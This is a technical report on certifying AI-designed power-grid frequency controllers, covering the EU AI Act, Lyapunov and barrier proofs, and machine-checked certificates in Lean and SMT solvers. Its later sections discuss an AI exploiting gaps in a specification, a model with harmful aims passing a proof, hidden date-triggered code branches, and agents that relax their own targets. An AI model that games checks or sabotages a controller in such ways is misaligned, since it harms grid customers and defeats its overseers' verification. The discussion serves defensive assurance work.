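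The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has most of the legal duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure. A grid operator that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

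For electricity, the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks its documents and quality system against the Act and signs a declaration of conformity without an outside body taking part, though national authorities can investigate afterwards. The declaration would therefore not give a grid operator the independent judgement that certification is supposed to provide.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. For AI built into products covered by certain other EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A controller in service before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by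 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether retraining a network counts as a significant design change is debatable.

### Is a balancing controller a safety component?

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), a system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or damage to property. Software that only improves cost or efficiency does not qualify. On this view, a balancing controller keeps the service running, while separate relays protect the equipment. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. One of the draft's examples is an AI that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but places the system outside the high-risk category because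 it sees no direct link to harm.

The July amendment supports the opposite answer. Its definition also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its intended purpose, including systems used only for optimisation or automation. If primary response failed on the example grid, load shedding would cut off 1.5 GW of demand within about four seconds, and some of the customers affected could depend on medical equipment at home. It would also be odd to regulate software that advises staff about grid stability, which the draft lists as high-risk, but not software that acts on grid stability directly.

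None of the electricity examples in the Commission's draft is an automatic balancing controller, and the examples are hard to reconcile. The draft classifies one anomaly detector for grid data as high-risk but not another that seems to do much the same job. It is not binding and predates the amended definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

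The amended text strengthens the case for inclusion, at least for primary response, where a failure can disconnect customers before anyone can step in. Dispatch software is easier to exclude because staff have time to correct its errors. The backup argument is weak where the backup is load shedding, which protects the grid by disconnecting customers.

Under the draft, even a safety component falls within the category only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system falls outside the category when a company without that status uses it. A transmission system operator is likely to have this status, but a small battery company may not. If hundreds of small sites ran the same faulty droop controller, the shared design error that worries Bell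 could threaten the grid without any of those sites being covered.

### Does AI-written code count as an AI system?

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that not all automated decision-making software qualifies. A trained network almost certainly qualifies. Fixing its weights doesn't change this, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

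It is less clear whether the definition covers explicit code. For example, a droop rule that adds 3.6 GW for each hertz of deviation multiplies two numbers, and an engineer could have copied the same line from a textbook. If legal status depended on who wrote the rule, two identical files could be treated differently, and an inspector couldn't tell them apart. The definition also describes the system in use, which no longer includes the AI that wrote the rule.

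But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and an AI-written rule does not fit that description. The recital also counts deriving algorithms from data as a form of inference. The absence of training does not settle the question either, because the Act provides for high-risk AI systems built without training a model and applies its data-quality rules only to their testing data.

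The argument against inclusion is much more convincing for a short formula than for a program with 50,000 thresholds that an AI extracted from a trained network. Such a program might behave almost exactly like the network, and excluding it would let a supplier avoid the Act by changing the file format.

The Commission's draft on Annex III notes that critical entities can make compliance with the AI Act a condition of purchase. A grid operator can therefore require compliance without waiting for a court ruling, and it could require the DO-333 evidence in the same contract.

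## Mathematical proofs that a controller keeps frequency stable

A mathematical proof can show that a balancing controller is stable, meaning that frequency settles after a disturbance, and that it is safe, meaning that frequency never crosses a limit while settling. The example grid's specification needs both, because it requires frequency never to fall below 49.2 Hz and to return to 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds. The two properties need different certificates, and a controller can have one property without the other.

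### Proving that frequency settles

A proof of stability usually rests on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of the system. Let x stand for the state of the grid model (its frequencies, angles and power outputs) and let x* be the state where it comes to rest. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around x* if

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region, and
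- dV/dt < 0 everywhere else in the region, when x changes as the model dictates.

The second and third conditions must hold at every point. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) stress in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* that training a neural network enforces them only at the finite set of points it samples. If the conditions do hold throughout, they guarantee stability for paths that start in any bounded set of states where V is below some level, provided the set lies wholly inside the region. Such a path can't leave the set, because V would have to rise, and so it ends at x*.

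The simplest grid model allows a complete proof in a few lines. Write the swing equation for a single rotating mass as

M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω) + p

Here ω is the deviation from nominal frequency as a fraction of 50 Hz, and all powers are fractions of the 30 GW demand. M is twice the inertia divided by the demand, which is 2 × 150 / 30 = 10 s on the example grid. D = 1 means demand falls by 1% when frequency falls by 1%, which is the 2% per hertz assumed earlier. The controller removes power u(ω) from the grid, so u is negative when frequency is low and the controller adds power. The imbalance p is a constant, equal to −0.06 after the loss of 1.8 GW.

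Suppose that u is continuous and never decreases as ω rises. Frequency is at rest when Dω + u(ω) = p. The left side rises steadily and without limit in both directions, so it equals p at exactly one frequency, ω*. Subtracting Dω* + u(ω*) = p from the swing equation gives

M dω/dt = −D(ω − ω*) − [u(ω) − u(ω*)]

Now take V = ½M(ω − ω*)², which is zero at ω* and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is M(ω − ω*) dω/dt, or

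dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)[u(ω) − u(ω*)]

If ω is above ω*, neither factor in the last product is negative. If ω is below ω*, neither factor is positive. Either way the product is at least zero, so

dV/dt ≤ −D(ω − ω*)² = −(2D/M)V

V therefore falls until frequency reaches ω*, which completes the proof. By the same inequality, the gap between ω and ω* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dt/M), so on the example grid it shrinks by at least 63% every 10 seconds.

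The droop response of 3.6 GW per hertz from the first section is u = 6ω in these units. With this response, frequency settles 0.43 Hz low, at 49.57 Hz, after a 1.8 GW loss. If something had pushed it down to 49.2 Hz, the guaranteed rate would bring it back above 49.5 Hz within 17 seconds, and the specification allows 60 seconds.

### Proving that frequency stays above a limit

The proof depends only on the shape of u, so it also holds for a controller that does nothing, because a u that is always zero never decreases. With that controller, the loss of 1.8 GW lowers the frequency until the fall in demand alone makes up for it, which happens at 47 Hz, 3 Hz below nominal. The grid model is stable at that frequency, even though it is far below the point where load shedding starts.

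A controller that does respond can also be stable but unsafe. The ten-second response in the first section eventually matches the loss, but only after frequency has fallen to 48.5 Hz, below the 49.2 Hz limit. Conversely, a controller that let frequency swing between 49.4 and 49.8 Hz forever would keep it above the limit but never let it settle.

For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier certificate, a function h that is zero or more in exactly the states the specification allows. For a lower frequency limit, h can simply be the distance above it, f − 49.2. The condition is that

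dh/dt ≥ −a × h

for some positive number a, in every allowed state and for every disturbance in the disturbance set. Frequency may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it nears the limit. The inequality implies that h never drops below its starting value times e^(−at), so if it starts positive it stays positive.

On the example grid, a shortfall of 6 GW makes frequency fall by 1 Hz per second. This calculation uses a = 1 per second and ignores the fall in demand as frequency drops, which only helps. At 49.5 Hz, the condition allows frequency to fall by 0.3 Hz per second. A 1.8 GW loss causes that rate of fall, so the controller need not act until frequency reaches 49.5 Hz. It must be supplying at least 1.2 GW at 49.3 Hz and the full 1.8 GW at 49.2 Hz. Its output must initially rise at 1.8 GW per second, which suits batteries but not a conventional power station. Halving a moves the start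 of the response to 49.8 Hz and halves the initial ramp to 0.9 GW per second.

This sort of calculation shows whether the available plant can meet the limit. When engineers use the condition to design a controller, they call h a control barrier function and require that in every allowed state at least one available control action satisfies the inequality. If the batteries are empty, there may be no such action, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

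*Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Zhang and Cortés, 2018) treats stability and the frequency limit as separate requirements and designs one controller to meet both. The safety proof uses Nagumo's theorem, which only requires frequency to stop falling when it reaches the limit. A controller based on that condition alone would do nothing until frequency reached the limit and then act abruptly, so Zhang and Cortés increase the control effort gradually as frequency nears the limit. They also show that if the resting frequency is inside the safe band, a grid that starts outside the band returns to it in finite time, with no further proof needed.

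*Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (Mo and Liu, 2025) adds limits on what generators can produce. One layer of its controller returns several connected areas to nominal frequency at the lowest cost, and a second layer corrects the first layer's commands when frequency nears a limit. Mo and Liu prove that the combined controller is stable and safe in a model with lossless lines and one equivalent generator per area. None of these controllers is a neural network, but a neural network controller would need the same two proofs.

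### Building the shape into a neural network

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) constructed a neural-network controller whose output always rises with frequency, which an ordinary neural network does not guarantee. Each controller reads the frequency at its own location and sets the power of a battery or other inverter-based resource there.

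The network adds up simple functions called ReLUs, each of which is zero up to a threshold and then a straight line. For frequencies above nominal, the ReLUs switch on one after another as frequency rises, and each one changes the slope of the total. If the first three contribute slopes of 6, −4 and 8, the total's slope is 6, then 2, then 10. An individual ReLU can contribute a negative slope as long as the total's slope never becomes negative. A mirror-image set handles frequencies below nominal, and both sets give zero at nominal frequency. Clipping the output at the inverter's power limit makes the curve flat there, which the proof allows.

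Cui and colleagues write each contribution as a difference between non-negative numbers and train those numbers instead, so every network that training can produce satisfies these constraints without a later check. They also prove that with enough ReLUs the design can approximate any reasonably smooth rising curve through the origin as closely as desired, so the constraints exclude only curves that fall somewhere.

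The stability proof extends the single-mass argument to a whole network. Each location has its own swing equation, and the power flowing along a line depends on the sine of the angle between the voltages at its ends. The Lyapunov function is the sum of the rotors' kinetic energy, the energy associated with these angles, and a small cross term that yields an exponential convergence rate. The result doesn't depend on the exact inertia or the layout of the lines, so an operator would not have to repeat the proof whenever a power station shut down.

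The theorem's guarantee of convergence is too broad. It covers every starting state in which the angles at connected locations differ by less than 90°, however fast the rotors are moving. The Lyapunov function decreases while these differences stay below 90°, but the proof doesn't establish that they stay there. Two rotors joined by a line behave much like a pendulum, and a hard enough push sends a pendulum over the top even though friction drains its energy. Zhang and Cortés avoid this problem by admitting only starting states with too little energy to reach 90°. The stability result still holds for a smaller region of this kind, but the error is a good reason to have a machine check such proofs.

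Cui and colleagues tested their design on a standard model of the New England grid with 10 generators and 39 nodes. The training score combined the largest frequency deviation with the amount of control power used (lower is better). Averaged over many random starting states, the monotone network scored about 11% lower than the best linear droop controller. After a sudden rise in load, frequency dipped by similar amounts under both controllers, but the network used much less power.

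A comparison with an unconstrained network is more important for certification. This network's training score also converged, and nothing in the training curve suggested a fault, so an assessor who relied on the training results would have accepted it. On the simulated grid, however, frequency went into large, unstable oscillations. Training had covered a finite number of two-second runs, and good behaviour in those runs did not carry over.

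Jiang, Cui and colleagues combined a learned rule with integral action, as in automatic generation control, to remove the steady error that droop control leaves. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022), they proved that this combination is also stable.

### What two short lags change

In the model behind the monotone proof, power changes the instant frequency does. Suppose instead that the example grid uses a linear rule, u = Kω, whose signal passes through a measurement lag of 0.2 s and an actuator lag of 0.5 s. (A lag of 0.5 s means that the output closes 63% of any remaining gap in half a second.)

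To test stability, look for solutions that grow or decay as e^(st). They exist when

(10s + 1)(0.2s + 1)(0.5s + 1) + K = 0

which multiplies out to

s³ + 7.1s² + 10.7s + (1 + K) = 0

The Routh test determines from the coefficients alone whether every solution decays. For a cubic that starts with s³, all the other coefficients must be positive and the product of the middle two must exceed the last. Here 1 + K must be less than 7.1 × 10.7 = 75.97, so K must be less than about 75. Just above that limit, frequency swings every 1.9 seconds, and each swing is larger than the last. The limit is lower when the grid has less inertia.

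In the model without lags, there is no limit on K. Both calculations are correct for the systems they describe, but only the model with lags resembles a grid.

A gain of 75 corresponds to 45 GW per hertz. Ordinary droop on the example grid is 3.6 GW per hertz, or K = 6, so an engineer who picked a conventional setting would never notice the missing lags. An AI that optimises a controller against the simple model might well choose a gain high enough for them to matter. In that model a steeper response always reduces the frequency deviation, so the search moves towards the gains that fail in practice unless the objective penalises the use of control power.

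A monotone network has no single gain, because its slope varies with frequency. If the slope is above 75 at the point where frequency settles, that point is unstable once the model includes the lags, even though the network has the shape that the original proof requires. In this example, keeping the slope below about 75 everywhere solves the problem. Popov's criterion, a classical test for feedback loops with one nonlinear element, shows that the loop is then stable with these two lags for any rising curve. An assessor can calculate the slopes from the network's weights, because the slopes are the running totals that the design already keeps above zero.

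Delays also weaken safety proofs. Primary control alone does not guarantee that frequency stays within its limits during a disturbance. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) adds a filter that adjusts each inverter's power only when frequency is close to a limit. The ideal version provably keeps frequency within its limits, but it needs instant information from the whole grid and unlimited power. The practical version uses local measurements and takes a short time to react.

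In simulations of a 39-node grid, sudden load increases totalling 525 MW pushed frequency past the permitted deviation of 0.07 Hz at several inverters when the filters were absent. With the filters, frequency stayed within the limit. Violations appeared once the filter's time constant exceeded about 0.012 s, and they appeared earlier and grew faster in a detailed electrical model than in the reduced model used for the design. When the inverters' power was capped, two of them reached the cap and frequency exceeded the limit at one of them.

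The paper also derives a bound on how far the practical filter can deviate from the ideal one, given its reaction time, measurement errors and power caps. This is more useful to an assessor than a guarantee for the ideal filter alone, because the operator can set the design limit tighter than the real limit by the size of the bound.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) includes more of the equipment in its proof. Its controller adjusts the settings of generator governors, so a command passes through several stages before it affects frequency. The simple barrier condition therefore no longer contains the control action, which appears only after differentiating h three times. The longer condition assumes that disturbances change smoothly, but a power station trip is abrupt. The paper simulates a trip by switching to a new set of equations, while its formal safety proofs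 use a gentle 2% rise in load. On the example grid, that rise would be 0.6 GW, a third of the loss the controller has to survive.

The review *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists several open problems for filters of this kind, including how to guarantee that a safe action exists when power and stored energy are limited, and how to keep the grid stable when many filters interact with different devices. It also notes that calculating frequency's rate of change from measurements amplifies noise, and that smoothing it adds delay.

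### A certified network on a microgrid

The stability proof in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) includes some of the lags. The paper describes a network trained to draw extra power briefly from the spinning rotor of a wind turbine when frequency falls. The reduced model has four state variables (generator speed, engine power, the governor's valve and turbine speed), so it covers an engine lag of 0.2 s and a governor lag of 0.1 s.

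The work begins by generating expert data with an optimisation program. For each of many sampled load changes, the program is given the size of the change in advance and finds the least control effort that keeps frequency above the limit. A controller in service does not have this information when a disturbance begins, so the network learns to reproduce the expert's actions from the four state variables.

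A neural network consists of linear operations and fixed nonlinear functions, and the nonlinear functions make a proof difficult. Next, Kamal and colleagues replace each nonlinear function with a pair of straight lines that enclose it, known as sector bounds. The S-shaped tanh function, for example, always gives a value between zero and its input. Anything proved for every function between the lines also holds for the network. However, the method may reject a good controller because the proof fails for some other function between the same lines.

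The next step is to look for a Lyapunov function of the form V = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown matrix, such that V falls at every time step for every behavior the sector bounds permit. After a change of variables, this becomes a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite (the matrix equivalent of being greater than zero). Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

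Training alternates between adjusting the weights to imitate the expert and adjusting the certificate to satisfy the stability inequality, while a penalty pulls the weights and the certificate towards agreement. Training stops when the mismatch between them is below a tolerance. Strictly, the certificate then applies to a network very close to the trained one, so an assessor should fix the final weights and solve the inequality again.

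Before testing the neural network, the team tried a linear controller trained on the same kind of data. Trained without a stability condition, the controller kept the first dip within the frequency limit, but frequency then began to diverge. It would have passed a test that recorded only the lowest point of that dip. Trained with a stability condition, the linear controller was stable and safe for one fixed disturbance but could not imitate the expert across disturbances of different sizes.

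In the reduced model, some of the neural network's trajectories fell slightly below the frequency limit. The expert it imitates uses as little power as possible, so the expert's trajectories run right along the limit, and a small imitation error can push frequency below it. The proof doesn't prevent this because it covers only stability. The limit affects the network only through the training data. Kamal and colleagues reply that load-shedding relays usually ignore such brief dips, and that a designer could train with a stricter limit. Both points are reasonable, but neither replaces a barrier certificate.

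The main test used a detailed simulation of a 60 Hz microgrid with 33 nodes, two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines. The frequency was not supposed to fall below 59.5 Hz. After a 0.75 MW disturbance, the lowest frequency was about 59.35 Hz without the controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. With the controller, the lowest frequency was also about 59.5 Hz after disturbances of 0.65 and 0.70 MW. The controller used more power for larger disturbances, although it did not receive their size as an input. These are good results, but tests of three disturbances cannot prove that the frequency will stay above the limit for all others, and the lowest frequencies left almost no margin.

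The simulated controller also differs from the certified one. Kamal and colleagues found that the network produced small outputs when there was no disturbance, so they added a deadband that sets small commands to zero. The deadband is not part of the matrix inequality, and it caused a visible jump in the turbine's power. The need for it is puzzling because the stability analysis leaves out the constant terms known as biases, and a network without biases outputs exactly zero when all its inputs are zero. The simulated network may have had terms that the proof did not cover.

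As written, the stability condition also leaves out the disturbance. It shows that frequency returns to nominal after a disturbance ends, whereas the single-mass proof covers a lasting loss. In a further simulation, two of these controllers ran together without communicating and kept both generators within the limit. The proof covers only one generator and one turbine, so the only evidence that two controllers don't disturb each other is from simulation.

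## Controllers and proofs written by AI and checked by machine

Cui and colleagues wrote their stability proof by hand, and the proof does not cover all the starting states in their theorem. An AI that designs controllers could produce proofs like this much faster than engineers can read them, so a machine has to check them. Dalrymple proposed that the AI supply a controller together with a certificate, and that a separate program accept or reject the pair. This protects the operator only if the program is sound and checks the right statement.

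### What a solver's answer means

One kind of checker is an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories). It searches for values of some variables that satisfy a given set of equations and inequalities. To check a certificate condition, an engineer turns it into a search for a counterexample. If the condition is that a Lyapunov function V falls everywhere except at rest, the query asks for a state away from rest where V does not fall. There are four possible answers:

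- Unsat: no such state exists, so the condition holds.
- Sat: the solver has found a state that violates the condition, and the designer can use it to correct the certificate.
- Delta-sat: a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. The condition itself may be true or false.
- Timeout: the solver ran out of time, which settles nothing.

Delta-sat is a result returned by dReal, a solver that handles sines and exponentials by loosening every inequality by a small amount, δ. It is common for stability conditions because they hold by only a small margin near the resting point. On the example grid with ordinary droop, V changes at a rate of −7(ω − ω*)², which is negative everywhere except at rest. With δ = 0.001, dReal searches for frequencies where the rate is above −0.001, and every frequency within 0.6 Hz of the resting point qualifies. Multiplying V by a million narrows that range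 to 0.0006 Hz but can't remove it. Some researchers exclude a small region around the resting point from the claim, which leaves that region without a guarantee. Z3, a solver that uses exact arithmetic, would quickly check this polynomial condition, but it does not support cosines.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, explain that a Lean statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. People and AI systems usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that fill in steps automatically. The kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, so a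 faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

Lean has no tolerance like δ, but a designer learns less from a rejected proof than from an SMT solver's counterexample, because the theorem may be true even though the proof fails. An assessor also has to check whether the author left a gap in the proof with the word "sorry" or assumed extra axioms. A standard command reveals both by listing every axiom the proof relies on.

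Doll and Shames are building a library of control theory in Lean. It contains a Lyapunov theorem for systems that change continuously, in steps, or both. It also contains the small-gain theorem for two systems that feed into each other. If the product of their gains (the most each can amplify a signal) is below 1, the loop is stable.

In the units of the swing equation, the example grid has a gain of 1 from power to frequency, and a droop controller has a gain of K. The small-gain theorem therefore proves stability only for K below 1, where K = 1 corresponds to 0.6 GW per hertz. Ordinary droop is six times steeper than this but still stable, because the stability limit on K with two short lags is about 75. A correct theorem can be too conservative to certify a good controller, so the AI has to find a suitable theorem as well as a proof.

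### One certificate from proposal to proof

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of checker with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model proposes a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, along with a controller if the problem needs one. Software then turns the conditions for that certificate into separate proof obligations and sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean. The model also writes the Lean proofs.

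The paper's running example has two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Every path starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The controls u₀ and u₁ must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

The barrier certificate B is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, positive inside it and negative outside. If no path can cross the circle outwards, no path can reach the forbidden disc. Proving this takes four obligations:

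1. The controls stay within their limits. They do, because x/(1 + x²) never exceeds ½ in size.
2. B is at least zero wherever a path can start. Its lowest value there is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.
3. B is negative throughout the forbidden disc. The disc's nearest point is 1.83 from the origin, where B is −2.3.
4. B is rising at every point on the circle, so paths there head inwards.

The solver cvc5 proved the control limits, and Z3 proved the two conditions on the sign of B. The condition on the circle was harder because it contains a cosine. dReal can handle cosines, but only if every variable has finite bounds, and the variables here range over the whole plane. A person might have noticed that no coordinate on the circle exceeds 1 and given dReal those bounds. cvc5 ran for 30 seconds without an answer, so the condition went to Lean. Lean rejected the model's first proof, which cited a theorem by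 the wrong name, and its second, which misapplied the replacement, but accepted the third.

The accepted argument is short. B changes at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in absolute value, so the next term is at least −0.7. The cosine term is never negative. B therefore rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

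The model wrote only the body of the proof and could not alter the statement it had to prove. An audit rejected any proof with gaps or extra axioms. When a certificate failed, the model could propose another, but the forbidden disc, the starting states and the control limits stayed the same.

A check like this would have exposed the error in Cui and colleagues' theorem. To prove convergence, Cao and colleagues require every starting state to lie in a bounded set where V is below some level. Cui's theorem lets the rotors start at any speed, so no bounded set contains all its starting states, and no one could have completed a proof like Cao's for it.

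### How often the method succeeds

Cao and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 105 systems, 80 of them from earlier publications, and tried four versions of the method.

| Version | Systems verified (of 105) |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 63 |
| SMT solvers only, with feedback | 57 |
| Lean only, with feedback | 60 |
| SMT solvers and Lean, with feedback | 81 |

The score for a single proposal comes from runs of the full method that needed no feedback. Those runs could use both kinds of checker, which is probably why they scored higher than the versions limited to one checker. SMT solvers are fast on polynomials, while Lean can handle many of the cosines and exponentials that SMT solvers can't.

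Some earlier tools had reported success on weaker statements. The team ran five of them on the systems each could handle, 51 in all, and the tools reported success on 19. Only 11 of those results held when the team rechecked them with no region cut out and no tolerance. Of the other eight, four ended in delta-sat, and four certificates from a tool that uses floating-point optimisation failed the recheck. These failures show that "verified" overstated what the tools had proved, not that the systems are unstable. The new method verified 40 of the 51 but missed two that an earlier tool had solved.

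Most of the 24 failures on the full benchmark were timeouts at the limit of 40 minutes per system. More time or a stronger model would probably raise the score.

This method requires trusting much more software than Lean's kernel. The 81 certificates involve 296 obligations, and SMT solvers settled 253 of them. These solvers are big, heavily optimised programs, and a bug in one could make it accept a false condition. An assessor applying aviation's standards would want evidence that each solver is dependable. The alternative is to require Lean proofs for everything, but when the team tried this on the same 81 certificates, it succeeded for only 64 within the time allowed.

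The largest systems in the benchmark have ten variables. Three instances, with three, five and seven variables, have the form of swing equations for several linked generators. Cao and colleagues report totals by task, not results for each system, so readers can't tell whether these three are among the 81. All three concern convergence, and none sets a frequency limit.

Ten variables are more than enough for the example grid, which has a single mass with two lags and needs three. The New England test grid, with ten generators, needs 19 even without governors or batteries, and a detailed British model needs far more.

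### From plain language to a controller

A specification usually starts as a sentence, and in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use language models to interpret it too. The five agents in their system, S2C, turn a written request into numbers, solve an optimisation problem to find the controller, test it in simulation, revise the numbers if the controller falls short, and write the final code.

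The certificate is a bound on the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a steady oscillation of any frequency. For a linear model, the bound follows from a linear matrix inequality, as the stability certificate did in the microgrid study by Kamal and colleagues. A numerical solver solves the inequality to within a small tolerance, and no proof checker confirms the result.

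With GPT-5, S2C found a stabilising controller for all 14 benchmark problems, which include aircraft, helicopters and a reactor. None is a power system, and none has more than four state variables. A single run of the basic optimisation, without the agents, succeeded on 57% of the problems. Li and colleagues also tried four other models. GPT-5 mini did nearly as well as GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B had success rates in the mid to high 80s per cent, and Llama-4 Maverick did worst.

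Success here meant only that the system was stable, though the user may have asked for more. In one case, the user gave high priority to keeping overshoot below 10%, but the final controller overshot by 34%, down from 94% at the first attempt. Its certified bound was well within the requested limit, but the optimisation took no account of overshoot. GPT-5's last output identified this as the cause of the overshoot and recommended either accepting the design or changing the method.

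Mistakes in turning words into numbers can be harder to notice. S2C instructs the model to interpret "strongly reject" disturbances as a norm of 1.5 to 2.0, whatever the system and its units. On the example grid, a controller that does nothing has a norm of 1.67 hertz per gigawatt. It would meet a limit of 2, even though a loss of 1.8 GW would take the frequency down to 47 Hz.

S2C also lets an agent relax the targets when a design can't meet them. That is reasonable while engineers are exploring options, but for certification, someone other than the designer has to set the targets, and the AI must not be able to change them.

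### Is the proved controller the one that runs?

A neural network usually exists in several forms, including the program that trained it, an exported file and the compiled version on a device. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can prove a property of one form while the device runs another. Exporting a network can lose steps that depend on its inputs. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but devices round numbers. A mistake in preparing the inputs can produce a valid certificate for the wrong calculation.

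A mistake in units would make the example grid's droop controller fail. The rule u = 6ω takes ω as a fraction of 50 Hz. If the surrounding software supplies the deviation in hertz instead, the effective gain is 300, four times the gain at which the grid with two lags becomes unstable. The proof would still be correct, and the controller file would still match the certified one.

TorchLean defines the network inside Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to prove properties of it. Outside programs may compute bounds on the network's output, but Lean checks their results against the same definition before accepting them. TorchLean can also model rounding explicitly. Rounding matters little where a proof has a wide margin, like the 0.3 in the running example, and much more where a condition is only just true.

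The proof does not cover code for graphics processors, which George and colleagues label as unverified. A small balancing controller could avoid that gap by running on an ordinary processor.

### Does the author still matter?

A proof that Lean's kernel accepts is equally valid whether its author was an expert, a careless model or a model trying to deceive its users. However, *A Categorical Approach to Four Problems in Control Theory* (2026) notes that "a formal theorem is only as strong as its statement," so this advantage applies only to the stated property.

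The specification for the example grid sets no upper limit on frequency, which is a serious omission. A controller could respond to the 1.8 GW loss with 5 GW of extra power, keep supplying it, and still comply. This would push frequency past the British legal limit of 50.5 Hz in about a second. An engineer is unlikely to design such a controller, but an AI that searches for anything that passes the check might. A model with harmful aims could exploit the same omission without writing a false step in its proof.

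Doll and Shames warn that Lean does not guarantee that definitions are correct, and that a slight change to one can make a wrong statement provable. The LLM2Cert paper, for example, defines a safety failure as a path that stays in the allowed region up to and including some time T and is in the unsafe set at T. This works when the unsafe set is a disc inside the region, but the paper also lets the unsafe set be everything outside the region. No path can then count as a failure, because it would have to be both inside and outside the region at T. An operator who set the region to 49.2 Hz and above, and the unsafe set to everything below that, could therefore prove that a controller that does nothing is safe. The paper's barrier theorem avoids the problem by requiring the path to stay in the region only before T, and none of the benchmark's safety tasks depends on the faulty case.

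A machine-checked proof is also only as good as its grid model. Lean would accept the single-mass stability proof even for gains at which the two lags make the system unstable. Researchers have started to use Lean for system identification, or fitting models to measured data, in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). But even a proved fitting method needs data that represent the grid as it will be when the controller runs.

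If the proof covers only a formula copied from the code, the rest of the code is unchecked and might contain a branch that changes the controller's behaviour on a certain date. A proof about the whole program would rule out any branch that breaks the frequency limits in the model, but the program could still wear out the batteries or send data to outsiders. The operator must also confirm that the installed program is the certified one. They can do this by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the file, but the hashes must also cover the settings and the code that prepares the inputs.

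Suppliers should say exactly which parts of an argument a machine has checked. *A Categorical Approach* does this for its own results in one chapter. For some of its problems, Lean has checked only components and special cases, and a written argument connects them to the full problem. An assessor would have to read that argument as carefully as any other proof on paper.

AI can now write enormous proofs, such as the 17 million lines of Lean with which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis states. A grid operator has to write its own statement, and people have to review it. It is useful to test the specification on controllers that engineers already know are bad. The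 example specification correctly rejects the controller that does nothing, but it accepts the one that responds with 5 GW. It also accepts one that lets the frequency swing between 49.4 and 49.8 Hz forever, unless the requirement to be back above 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds also means staying there. Before anyone looks for a proof, the specification needs an upper frequency limit and a requirement that the frequency stay above 49.5 Hz once it has recovered.

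## Computed worst cases for neural networks and grid models

Someone has to find a certificate before a machine can check it, and the largest systems in LLM2Cert's benchmark had only ten variables. Other methods calculate limits that cover every possible behavior of a model. They bound the most extreme output of a neural network over all permitted inputs, or how far frequency can move over time in a grid model with its controller attached.

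### Bounding a neural network

A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. The difficulty lies in the number of combinations. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the standard way to hand the problem to an optimisation program. Let z be a unit's input, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let y be its output. Add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and require

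- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z,
- y ≤ u × b, and
- y ≤ z − l × (1 − b).

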